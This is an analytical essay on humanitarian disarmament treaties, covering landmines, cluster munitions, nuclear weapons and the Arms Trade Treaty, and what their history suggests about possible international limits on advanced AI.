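The largest obstacle to drawing on the ICRC's legitimacy for limits on AI in general is its mandate, which covers armed conflict and other violence. ICRC (2019), a paper for the CCW, discusses self-driving cars, industrial robots and aircraft autopilots, but only to show that civilian safety standards already require human supervision and a way to deactivate the machine. Another ICRC paper considers the use of AI in war for navigation and surveillance as well as targeting. The 2021 recommendations and the 2026 appeals concern weapons.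 The ICRC has adopted a policy on its own use of AI in humanitarian work, but it appears to have taken no public position on whether states should limit civilian or general-purpose AI.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could perhaps address some of the risks from AI without changing its mandate. In 2002 it appealed to governments, scientists and the biotechnology industry to keep advances in the life sciences out of weapons. The appeal extended to civilian laboratories because their discoveries might be used in war. The same reasoning would allow the ICRC to speak about a general-purpose AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The ICRC would have much less standing to call for a ban on developing superintelligence in peacetime.

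## Does a ban need a weapon of low military value?

Sceptics of humanitarian disarmament often argue that armies give up only the weapons they can do without. If so, campaigners have had less influence than they think, and their method will fail against any weapon that armies want to keep. The argument depends on military utility, which is how much a weapon helps its users compared with the alternatives.

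The strong version of the claim is that governments ban only nearly useless weapons. A single government that gave up an effective weapon would refute it. The weak version is that governments may ban a useful weapon, but the ban holds only while members believe their alternatives are good enough. A counterexample would be a government that kept to a ban while believing it needed the weapon.

### Gas, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

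Poison gas is the usual example in support of the strong version. The online essay *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes a Politico article that puts gas deaths in the First World War at about 91,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of the total. Troops soon had masks, and the wind sometimes blew the gas back over the army that released it.

But gas worked well against people without masks. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents during the Cold War, which they would hardly have done if gas were useless. By the time they agreed to destroy these stocks, both had nuclear weapons and much better conventional ones. This history fits the weak version better than the strong one. Any of the chemical weapons convention's 193 members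 may leave on 90 days' notice, but none has, as the lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Disarmament Treaties Prohibiting Anti-Personnel Mines and Cluster Munitions* (2025). Syria, however, went on using gas after it joined in 2013.

Cluster munitions are a clearer problem for the strong version of the claim. Britain gave up the M85 only five years after using it in Iraq, and Norway gave up a large part of its artillery ammunition. Casey-Maslen defends both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties but accepts that the weapons are useful in battle, so members gave up a real advantage. The cluster munitions treaty limited that loss by letting armies keep sensor-guided shells such as BONUS. Blinding lasers are a poor test because states banned them before any army had learned how useful they would be.

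Nuclear-armed states consider nuclear weapons more useful than any other weapon, yet 122 states voted for a treaty banning them. This refutes the strong version of the claim that a ban needs a weapon of low military value, but only if a ban counts as soon as other countries have written it, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. A weapon's usefulness seems to affect who joins a treaty more than whether the treaty gets written.

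### The 1996 study of landmines

In January 1994 the ICRC asked a group of military experts about landmines. They all agreed that mines were a legitimate weapon and that they knew of no viable alternative. The ICRC still called for a ban on antipersonnel mines the following month, and later commissioned a study of how the mines had performed in war.

Brigadier Patrick Blagden wrote most of the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996). He had been a combat engineer and weapons researcher in the British Army and then the UN's senior adviser on mine clearance. The study covers 26 conflicts since 1940, from the desert campaigns in Egypt and Libya to the month-long fighting between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. Blagden had to rely on open sources and officers' recollections, because he could find almost no published military research on what antipersonnel mines added to anti-tank mines.

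In military doctrine, a minefield delays attackers and steers them to where defenders can shoot at them, so soldiers must watch it and fire on anyone trying to cross. In many of Blagden's cases, the soldiers did not do this, or the attackers got through anyway.

- In Rhodesia, the army stopped covering a 359-kilometre minefield after a few months, and guerrillas dug their way through with shovels.
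- In Korea, Chinese infantry attacked straight across the minefields around United Nations positions and accepted the casualties.
- In Kuwait, Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines. An American division that had expected to need 18 hours to break through needed two.
- In Namibia, South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30-kilometre barrier in 1988. It would have taken months to build, and an enemy could have driven around it in about half an hour.

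The study found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. At best they had "marginal tactical value" under demanding conditions, and they caused the armies that laid them more casualties and loss of mobility than those armies usually admitted. In Geneva in February 1996, eight officers from eight countries agreed on the study's conclusions, including that the harm to civilians far outweighed the mines' limited utility. By August 1997, 55 officers in 19 countries had endorsed the study. Another ten officers, including some from Ukraine and the United States, reviewed and reaffirmed it in 2004, according to the ICRC.

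These endorsements carry limited weight. The ICRC had already called for a ban when it commissioned the work, it invited officers who agreed to add their names, and the 1994 panel had reached the opposite conclusion just as unanimously. The US Army still maintained that mines saved its soldiers' lives and allowed it to field a smaller force. Finland's defence ministry called mines essential against invasion. Blagden replied that an invader from the east would probably come in armoured vehicles with modern breaching equipment.

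Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, objected to the charge that Australian forces had not kept full records of their minefields in Vietnam. In a letter that the ICRC printed in the study, he wrote that they had recorded, fenced and eventually cleared the minefields. He may have been right about the records, but *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025) reports that mines in one of those minefields, an 11-kilometre barrier, killed 55 of Australia's own soldiers and wounded some 250.

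The study also set a high standard by asking whether mines had decided the outcome of a war. Few single weapons would meet it, and a commander may only want to delay an enemy company for an hour. In *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, written for the Canadian defence department, Roy and Friesen (1999) asked the more practical question of what Canada's army had lost by giving up its mines. They found that antipersonnel mines had not won wars but had made movement difficult for small units and affected the pace of operations. In Vietnam, mines and booby traps caused up to 11 per cent of American combat deaths. But Roy and Friesen also found that other weapons used together, such as artillery, mortars and machine guns, had been at least as effective and could replace mines. Both studies suggest that armies could do without antipersonnel mines, but Roy and Friesen's findings make it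 hard to call the mines useless.

### What armies believe

A government decides whether to join a ban based on what it thinks a weapon can do, and it may be wrong. Blagden complained that armies had accepted the value of antipersonnel mines almost without question. Sweden's army chief said in 1994 that mines were not vital to the country's defence, while Swedish defence officials told Blagden that they were an essential defence against invasion. Because officials within one government disagreed this much, a campaign had room to influence their views.

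The ICRC's study was an attempt to do that. Campaigners can also draw attention to the harm a weapon does without disputing its perceived utility. Casey-Maslen writes that Sweden's reluctance to support a total ban ended when the public learned of the army's alleged plan to scatter mines across parts of Sweden that an invader would occupy. Swedes could object to mines in their own countryside even if they thought the mines would work.

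A ban can also lower a weapon's actual utility. The 1996 study urged governments to develop better clearance equipment so that mines would become "progressively less useful". Tollefsen and Evans, who work for the ICRC, note that few production lines remain and that mine design has hardly changed since the 1980s. They take the lack of innovation as a sign that the weapon is obsolete. It could equally result from the treaty, since most governments have promised not to develop new mines. If so, governments that went back to mines might be able to improve them.

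### Five countries leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, they said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland made the same decision soon afterwards. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026), and Poland's on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

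The ministers based their case on the danger from Russia and the freedom to choose their weapons, rather than on evidence that mines had worked. On the day Lithuania left the treaty, its defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, cited both deterrence and defence, according to Xinhua's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) suggests that the governments mainly wanted to show they would use every means to defend themselves. Showing resolve may have some military value if it makes an invader hesitate. But any dramatic step would show resolve, so this motive does not establish that the governments needed mines in particular.

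At least two of the five have planned to do more than send a signal. Officials in Lithuania and Finland expected domestic production of the mines to start in 2026, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports that Finland's armed forces also planned to begin training conscripts to use the mines that year. None of the five is among the countries where the campaign's annual survey found new use of antipersonnel mines, as listed in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

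Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention, and the other four had never joined it. Those four had accepted a ban on mines but remained free to use cluster munitions, so they had never accepted humanitarian bans on every weapon they might want.

Supporters of withdrawal argue that leaving the Ottawa Convention does less harm than campaigners fear. The Lieber Institute's *What Is Left After Leaving Ottawa?* points out that unexploded shells and bombs also endanger civilians for decades, and that the general laws of war still bind a country that has left. Finland will keep funding mine clearance abroad and remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. But the laws of war allow an army to lay mines against soldiers, which the treaty forbids.

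### Ukraine and the withdrawal clause

Under Article 20 of the landmine treaty, a country that gives six months' notice of leaving stays bound until the end of any war it is fighting when the notice runs out. A country invaded five months after giving notice therefore could not leave. This gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

By 2025 it was too late for Ukraine to leave that way. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June, and parliament passed a bill to withdraw. Zelensky hoped that mines would help Ukraine reach "at least parity" with Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. Roman Kostenko, a member of parliament, argued from reciprocity: "We cannot remain bound by restrictions when the enemy faces none" (quoted in Meduza's *Zelensky signs decree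 to withdraw Ukraine from landmine ban treaty* (2025)).

Ukraine defended the suspension it declared that July by citing Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in rare cases lets a state out of a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the current situation when Ukraine joined, and that the ban now limited the country's right to self-defence, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine on dropping mine restrictions*.

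Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, examines the legal case for suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). The landmine treaty has no suspension clause. Even if the right to withdraw implied a lesser right to suspend, Article 20's wartime delay on withdrawal would apply to suspension too. Russia's use of mines does not legally excuse the suspension either, because Russia never joined the treaty and so cannot have breached it.

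The remaining ground is a change of circumstances, under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Ukraine would have to show that the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, that the change had radically transformed its obligations, and that the parties had not foreseen the change. No international tribunal has accepted such a claim since the Convention entered into force. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict, and that members promised to obey the mine ban "under any circumstances".

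Kolb is less certain. He thinks Ukraine may have joined on the unspoken assumption that it would never face an invader that used mines. However, Ukraine knew when it joined that Russia was outside the treaty, so the disadvantage was no surprise, even if the invasion was. Kolb concludes that the suspension could not take effect immediately anyway, because the Vienna Convention requires a procedure involving the other members. Switzerland and a few other governments formally objected, and at their annual meeting in December 2025 the members concluded that the treaty does not permit suspension.

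Ukraine had broken the treaty long before it tried to suspend it. It still had almost six million antipersonnel mines when its deadline for destroying them expired in 2010, and more than three million when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, according to Casey-Maslen. UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had used mines in 2024 and 2025, and the campaign's 2026 survey found that it had been using them. Article 20 has kept Ukraine legally bound by the treaty but has not stopped its forces from laying mines.

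### Mines and drones

Tollefsen and Evans argue that drones can now do the work of antipersonnel mines, which would mean the five governments have misjudged their alternatives. Drones can watch a stretch of ground continuously and attack whatever crosses it, and commanders can send them elsewhere when the front moves. Tollefsen and Evans cite an estimate that drones account for up to 80 per cent of troop casualties. They also cite analyses of the war's first 1,000 days by Russia's defence ministry and Norway's defence research institute, which contain no significant evidence that antipersonnel mines gave either side a measurable advantage.

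But Tollefsen and Evans admit that such reports rarely separate antipersonnel mines from anti-vehicle mines, so the analyses may have been unable to detect such an advantage. In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields containing both types badly slowed Ukraine's offensive in the south, while artillery, helicopters and drones fired on the troops trying to get through. After losing many of their breaching vehicles, Ukrainian engineers often had to clear paths on foot. This counts against Blagden, who in 1996 thought soldiers were unlikely to clear anti-tank mines by hand in a war between armoured forces and discounted the use of antipersonnel mines to stop them.

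His main finding has held up better. The Russian minefields worked because the defenders kept them under observation and fire, which he had considered essential. No one can say how much the antipersonnel mines contributed on their own.

Drones compete with mines but can also make them more useful. A drone can spot soldiers held up by a minefield, and UN News reported that Ukraine had apparently used drones to lay some of its own mines. If an army can quickly place mines where it needs them, Tollefsen and Evans's criticism that mines are static matters less.

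Tollefsen and Evans's argument about cost is also weak. They estimate that an American artillery shell filled with self-destructing mines would cost $13,500 at 2025 prices, and contrast this with commercial surveillance systems at around $2,000, though they concede that the two are not directly comparable. But the ICRC's 1996 study put the price of a simple mine at $3. They are more convincing when they doubt that mines would suit the eastern border. Snow and floods can shift mines or stop them working, and the region's marshes already slow invading troops and vehicles.

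Antipersonnel mines probably help a defender who can cover the minefield with fire, mainly by making anti-tank mines harder to clear. But there is little evidence that they would add much to the drones, artillery and anti-tank mines that the treaty already lets its members use.

### Luxury, threat or misjudgement

One explanation for the withdrawals is that countries were only ever willing to accept the ban in peacetime. Sydorenko and Ivasiv (2025) argue in *Security vs. Norms* that many Central and Eastern European countries joined in the optimism after the Cold War and saw the treaty as a step towards NATO and the European Union. The second motive fits the Baltic states, which joined the treaty between 2003 and 2005 and entered both organisations in 2004, but not Poland, which was already a longstanding member of both when it ratified the treaty in 2012. Finland also joined the treaty in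 2012, 17 years after it entered the European Union and 11 years before it entered NATO.

Finland is nevertheless the best evidence for the luxury reading. Its defence ministry had called antipersonnel mines essential in 1995, and nothing suggests that its soldiers later came to think them worthless. The government could presumably accept the ban because invasion seemed unlikely. Finland left the ban after joining NATO. It had more allies to rely on than ever before, but the danger had grown faster than its alternatives to mines had improved.

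A second explanation is that governments learned from the war in Ukraine that they had underestimated mines. They had three years to study the fighting between the full-scale invasion and the decision to leave. Yet the ministers cited Russia's aggression, not a reassessment of mines. The change in threat explains more, although it does not by itself explain why the governments waited until 2025. Growing doubts that year about American protection may have contributed, since a small country's most important alternative to its own weapons is an ally's army.

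All this supports the weak version of the claim, provided that "good enough" depends on how much danger a government thinks it is in. But the weak version becomes circular if we judge whether a government has faith in its alternatives only by whether it stays or withdraws, because then no evidence could count against the claim. A better test is to compare countries that face similar dangers but have made different choices.

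Of the NATO countries that share a land border with Russia, only Norway is still in the landmine treaty. Its border is less than 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, so Norway has less ground to defend there than Finland does. Norway also led the negotiations on cluster munitions, and leaving would damage its reputation more. Lebanon is a harder case for the weak version. It joined in May 2026, although Israel, which has invaded it several times, remains outside the treaty. Lebanon's experience of mines has largely been of those that other forces left in its fields, whereas Finland had planned its defence around laying them.

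## How great powers resist treaties made without them

A government thinking of joining a ban has to guess how a powerful ally will react, as well as consider the weapon itself and the threats from its neighbors. Great powers have tried hard to influence what governments expect that reaction to be.

A great power can block a proposal in a consensus forum, as the United States and Russia did with negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026. When other states have left the forum to negotiate without them, great powers have offered a rival negotiation, pressed allies to stay out, denied that the treaty affects them, boycotted the talks, or joined the talks to weaken the text. Most documented cases involve the United States. Russia and China rejected the same three bans but mostly stayed away.

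### Rival forums

In January 1997, three months after Canada invited every government to sign a landmine treaty, the Clinton administration announced that it would seek a worldwide ban in the Conference on Disarmament. A serious argument for using the conference was that Russia and China were members. But it works by consensus, and its members could not agree even to start negotiating. It has never negotiated a treaty on mines. By August 1997 the United States had decided to join the Oslo talks instead.

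The attempt to bring cluster munitions back to the CCW lasted longer and came closer to success. In 2007 the United States responded to Norway's Oslo Process by calling for CCW negotiations, which it had opposed the year before, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. Human Rights Watch (2008) reported that an early draft would have let states use all their existing cluster munitions for up to 20 years. The draft failed in November 2008, less than three weeks before governments signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo.

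In 2010 the new chair of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, the Philippine diplomat Jesus Domingo, proposed banning cluster munitions made before 1980. The following June he submitted a full text, the group's *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011), which would have treated weapons very differently from the Convention on Cluster Munitions already in force.

| Cluster munition | Domingo's draft of June 2011 | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
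|---|---|---|
| Made before 1980 | Banned at once | Banned |
| Made since 1980, with no safeguard against duds | Banned, but a state could go on using it for up to 12 years | Banned |
| Made since 1980, with at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct device | Allowed | Banned |
| Leaves no more than 1 per cent duds | Outside the protocol altogether | Banned |

Both texts exempted weapons such as BONUS that have all five features listed in the convention's Article 2. The draft's single-safeguard rule went much further and would probably have allowed the Israeli M85, despite that weapon's record in Lebanon. The safeguard had to "effectively ensure" that duds could no longer explode, but the draft set no test for this and named no one to check a claimed failure rate of 1 per cent. A weapon with that rate fell outside the protocol, so the duty to clear duds would not have applied to it.

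Harold Koh, the U.S. State Department's legal adviser, argued for the protocol in a briefing published as *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011). He said that countries outside the Oslo convention held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stockpiles and that many would never join it. The 1980 rule alone would prohibit more than two million American cluster munitions, about a third of the country's stock and more than the convention had prohibited for all its members combined. He called the two treaties complementary, and the draft stated that it would not change the duties of the convention's members.

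This argument is strong if the weapons to be banned were likely to kill anyone. A diplomat from a member of the convention doubted that they were, and told Arms Control Today (*Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*) that banning them helped civilians only if their owners actually meant to use them. The newest of these weapons were more than thirty years old. For the rest of its stock, the United States had promised in 2008 that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. Human Rights Watch (2011) pointed out that the draft protocol required less than this policy.

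Opponents also feared that the protocol would weaken the law. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) warned that states had never before adopted a humanitarian treaty weaker than an existing one on the same subject. Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's president, made a similar objection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ICRC chief says proposed cluster bomb pact is weak*. Koh answered that overlapping treaties are common. He was right, and the protocol would not have released any member of the convention from its legal duties. But an army accused of using cluster munitions could have replied that it was obeying a UN treaty on them, which would have made the weapons much harder to stigmatise.

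The convention's supporters also had reason to complain about how the chair had run the talks. Norway's delegate said that the text had hardly changed over several meetings despite many objections. In July, Norway, Austria and Mexico had submitted an alternative with fewer binding duties and no definition of cluster munitions, to avoid endorsing any particular type. The conference never really debated it. Ireland's government later said that it would have accepted a protocol that was compatible with the convention and reduced civilian casualties (Oireachtas, 2012).

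Opposition grew as the review conference went on. In the opening exchanges, 29 states said there was no consensus, according to Article 36's *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use*. Independent Catholic News counted 36 on 23 November, and two days later more than 50 of the CCW's 114 members spoke against the text. Australia and Germany, both members of the convention, had been willing to work with the text. UNA-UK's *States reject attempt to weaken cluster munitions ban* records that Britain was not. The talks ended without a mandate for further work, according to early reports cited in Kimball's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*.

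The consensus rule had now worked against the great powers. Consensus favours governments that can accept existing law, and until 2008 those were the ones that wanted to keep their weapons. By 2011 the ban was in force, and its members lost little if the CCW agreed on nothing. The core group's best defence against the rival forum had been to finish its own treaty first. The CCW draft might have failed even without opposition from the ban's members, though, because Pakistan called the 1980 cutoff "arbitrary" and India also had reservations.

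Rejecting the draft treaty on cluster munitions had a drawback. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped its own 2018 deadline, which would have been harder if the deadline had been in a treaty. But the draft would have let the United States defer compliance well into the 2020s, and 67 senators would first have had to approve it. The fifty states that rejected it probably gave up less than Koh suggested.

### Pressure on allies

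On 17 October 2016, ten days before a UN committee voted on whether to negotiate a nuclear ban, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper, which ICAN (2016) publicised. The United States asked them to vote no "and not to merely abstain", and to stay out of any talks that followed.

According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2017), the paper also explained Washington's worry that a ban signed by allies could create legal obstacles to extended deterrence, the American promise to protect them with nuclear weapons. A passage quoted in a comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) adds that such a treaty could affect states that never joined it. Its effects might begin before it entered into force, because signing alone creates some duties.

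ICAN treated the leaked American document as an admission that a ban would matter, although American officials had publicly dismissed a ban as meaningless. The two positions are compatible, since a treaty could fail to remove a single Russian warhead and still make it harder for the United States to base its own in Belgium. But the leak gave campaigners an official source to cite when sceptics told them that a ban would change nothing. The Dutch peace group PAX had tried to calm the allies' fears the same month, arguing in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) that members of a ban could still take part in joint operations unless these involved nuclear weapons.

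Every NATO member voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained and later joined the talks. The paper's effect on these votes is hard to judge, since many of the allies already opposed a ban. The instruction not to abstain probably mattered most to governments whose publics strongly supported disarmament, which might otherwise have abstained.

In October 2020, when 47 states had ratified the treaty and it needed 50 to enter into force, the United States also wrote to governments that had already ratified, telling them that they had "made a strategic error" and should withdraw. The letter claimed that all five original nuclear powers and the NATO allies were united against the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). ICAN's director, Beatrice Fihn, called the letter a sign of nervousness, perhaps even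 "straightforward panic". The treaty had its fiftieth ratification three days after that report, and none of the recipients withdrew.

The 2016 paper went to governments that the United States had promised to defend with nuclear weapons. Most recipients of the 2020 letter had no such promise to lose, and the letter, as reported, offered them nothing in return for a public reversal. The ban also affected some American allies less than others. The Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951 but ratified the ban in February 2021. It hosts no American nuclear weapons and has no part in planning their use, so the ban interfered much less with its alliance.

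### Denying that the treaty has legal effect

On 7 July 2017, the day negotiators adopted the nuclear ban treaty, the American, British and French ambassadors to the UN declared that their countries did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". The Wire reported that their legal obligations would therefore not change.

The three ambassadors were stating the obvious point that a treaty binds only the states that join it. They were also rejecting in advance any claim that the ban was contributing to customary law. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* describes custom as unwritten law that grows out of a general practice which states accept as law. Once a customary rule exists, it binds every state, including those that never agreed to it in writing. A treaty can contribute to custom if enough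 states outside it start to behave as though its rules applied to them too.

They were relying on the doctrine of the persistent objector, under which a state may remain exempt from a rule only if it objects while the rule is still forming. The state must object clearly and repeatedly, and make its objection known to other states. In 1951 the International Court of Justice found that a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of bays could not bind Norway because Norway had always opposed it.

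The persistent objector doctrine is less secure than the ambassadors' tone suggested. Green, in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, calls it well known but controversial, and some lawyers doubt that states have used it often enough to show that it exists. States also cannot use it to exempt themselves from a peremptory norm, which helps explain why members of the nuclear ban treaty want to establish one.

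For now the nuclear-armed states hardly need the persistent objector doctrine, which exempts a state from a customary rule it opposed while the rule was forming. Nine states keep nuclear weapons and some thirty others rely on them, so there is no general practice of renouncing them. Objecting protects these states in case one develops, and it requires little more than repeating the same statements. Hill (2021), in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, records that NATO's governing council issued its own statement of opposition on the day the treaty opened for signature and another in December 2020.

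Such a statement protects a government from the treaty's rules, but the choices of people who must follow those rules can still affect it. Hill gives the example of a multinational company with a branch in a member state. The treaty forbids members, and people and companies under their jurisdiction, from assisting with nuclear weapons, so the ban might complicate a NATO purchase even though no NATO country has joined. Legal denial has also failed to stop the campaign, as was always likely.

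### Staying away or joining in

When talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons opened in March 2017, the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, told reporters outside the hall that almost forty countries were staying away. The boycott let those countries treat the treaty as something that didn't concern them. It also removed nearly everyone who might have argued for a milder text, and Human Rights Watch says their absence made ambitious provisions easier to adopt.

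The states that boycotted the nuclear ban treaty negotiations could not have blocked the treaty by attending. If all 35 states that voted against negotiations in December 2016 had attended and joined the Netherlands in voting no, the treaty would still have passed by 122 votes to 36, or 77 per cent in favour, above the required two-thirds. They could have softened the text by proposing amendments and winning over some moderate delegations. But Washington may not have wanted a softer text, because a treaty with an exception for NATO would have been easier for NATO members to join.

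In 1997 the United States took the opposite course with landmines. It attended the Oslo negotiations, failed to get its exceptions and had to refuse the treaty in front of the world's press, which was more embarrassing than a boycott. The core group's entry condition and two-thirds voting rule had helped protect the text. According to Human Rights Watch, Canada had set a similar condition from the beginning, when it allowed only states that endorsed a draft declaration to participate fully in the first Ottawa conference. A conference called by the UN General Assembly can't set such a condition, because every member state may attend. The nuclear coalition therefore depended on the voting rule and on its opponents' decision not to attend.

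The United States made the most successful attempt to weaken a humanitarian disarmament treaty. It took no part in the cluster munitions negotiations, but it lobbied allies who did, and they secured Article 21, the exception for joint operations. The United States had to do little itself because its allies argued for the exception.

### When the holdout has something members need

Great powers have had little success stopping these treaties. Neither rival forum produced an agreement, and no boycott or letter prevented a treaty from entering into force. Great powers have been more successful at keeping particular states from joining, mostly states that received something from them that the treaty would put at risk.

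A great power that stays out of breakaway negotiations loses its veto over the text but keeps its influence in other institutions that the members rely on. Hill doubts, for example, that a NATO ally that joined the nuclear ban could stay in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. He expects other allies to penalise joining, and notes that they could do so over matters unrelated to nuclear weapons. NATO's partner countries are freer to join, and Austria, Ireland, Kazakhstan and Malta had all done so by 2021. But NATO members approve each partner's cooperation plan by consensus, so a single ally could block one. Switzerland's government concluded in 2018 that the risks of joining outweighed the benefits, partly because Swiss security depended on its neighbours and on NATO.

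In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The following year, the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. New Zealand kept its policy and later helped lead the campaigns against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. It could take this risk because it was far from any likely enemy, whereas the same choice would have been more dangerous for Estonia.

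If a holdout controls something that prospective members need, the record suggests that they will first ask for an exception. They may join if the exception leaves most of the ban intact, as Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions did. If they need what the treaty prohibits, an exception would defeat the ban's purpose and they will probably stay out, as NATO's members did with the nuclear weapons ban in 2017. The holdout could then keep these states out without persuading them that the weapon is acceptable, and the treaty would consist mainly of states with little to lose.

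This would be a more serious problem for limits on advanced AI than it was for any of the three weapons. Even nuclear protection mattered directly to only about thirty of America's allies, so well over a hundred governments were free to write a ban. Companies in the United States and China supply most of the world's leading AI models, and governments, hospitals and firms almost everywhere use them. If Washington or Beijing made access to those models depend on staying out of a treaty, it could pressure nearly every potential member, including the core group.

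## Regulating instead of prohibiting: the Arms Trade Treaty

Campaigners for arms trade controls sought regulation instead of a ban, and they negotiated with the United States rather than bypassing it. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers tanks, warplanes, warships, missiles, rifles and other conventional weapons that nearly every government buys. The disarmament specialist César Jaramillo classes it as arms control rather than disarmament because it accepts the lawful trade in these weapons as legitimate.

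A prohibition makes a weapon or activity illegal for every member, whatever the reason for it, while a regulation allows it under certain conditions. An official in a landmine treaty state who receives a request to export mines only has to establish that they are mines, but one who reviews a request to export rifles under the Arms Trade Treaty has to find out who will use them, what those users have done before and how likely they are to do it again.

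Regulation therefore requires a permanent system, including a list of controlled goods, a licensing office and yearly reports. Control Arms (2026), the coalition that campaigned for the treaty, points out in a guide to licensing decisions that the treaty's duties fall on the state as a whole. So licensing officials should gather the information that any part of their government can reasonably obtain.

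Regulation also gives campaigners more work than a single demand for a ban would. They have to follow a stream of licensing decisions, many of them confidential, and they need lawyers and trade data to challenge any of them. They also attend the treaty's meetings alongside the arms industry. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on the treaty's August conference lists PAX and Amnesty International France among the observers, along with the ammunition maker Nammo and the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association.

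### Consensus first, then a vote

In 1997 Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other Nobel Peace Prize winners proposed a code for arms sales. Buyers would have had to promote democracy, protect human rights and be open about military spending, and a buyer that failed any one condition would have faced something close to an embargo. Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), a history and legal analysis of the treaty, records that this seemed too ambitious. In 2001 campaign groups rewrote the proposal around obligations that states already had. In 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam and the International Action Network on Small Arms launched the Control Arms campaign to turn the proposal into a treaty.

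Governments showed little interest until Costa Rica and Britain, itself a large arms exporter, took up the idea. In 2006 they and five partners (Argentina, Australia, Finland, Japan and Kenya) put a resolution to the UN General Assembly asking for a study of a possible treaty. The Assembly adopted it in December by 153 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 24 countries abstaining.

The Obama administration agreed in October 2009 to take part in negotiations, provided that the conference worked by consensus. Supporters of the treaty had the votes to refuse this condition but accepted it, presumably because rules for the arms trade seemed worth much less without the United States, the largest exporter.

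The first conference, in July 2012, ended without a treaty after the United States asked for more time. A second, in March 2013, produced a text that the United States could accept, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. China, India and Russia were among the 23 states that abstained.

The vote bypassed the three objectors, but the text kept every concession negotiators had made to avoid other vetoes. The United States and Russia had opposed full coverage of ammunition, so members must assess ammunition exports but need not report them. China had resisted any mention of gifts and loans, so it is unclear whether the treaty covers weapons that a government gives away. Small Arms Survey found few unqualified obligations in the text, partly because some exporters wanted to commit only to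 what they were already doing.

### How an exporter is supposed to decide

Articles 6 and 7 contain the core of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), which requires an exporting government to answer five questions in order.

1. Would the export break a UN arms embargo or another treaty that binds the exporter? If so, the government must refuse.
2. Does the government know, when it decides, that someone would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes? If so, it must refuse.
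3. If neither applies, could the arms undermine peace and security, or help someone commit a serious violation of the laws of war or human rights, or a terrorist or organised crime offence?
4. Could the exporter and the buyer do anything to reduce these risks?
5. Does an "overriding risk" remain? If so, the government must refuse. Otherwise it may approve the export.

The first two questions, from Article 6, work like a prohibition, because no benefit can justify an export that fails them. The other three, from Article 7, leave much more to judgement, especially through the word "overriding". Most of the governments that spoke on the point wanted "substantial" instead, but the United States strongly supported "overriding".

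Switzerland reads "overriding" risk in the treaty to mean that harm is more likely than not. New Zealand declared that it would read the word as "substantial". The American position implied that a sale's security benefits could outweigh the danger of abuses. Suppose officials estimate a 40 per cent chance that a buyer will use its new jets in serious violations. Switzerland's test would allow the sale and New Zealand's would probably forbid it, while the American answer would depend on how useful the buyer was as an ally. The UN's translators also had trouble with the word, first writing "significant risk" in Russian and "clear risk" in Spanish, and later correcting both.

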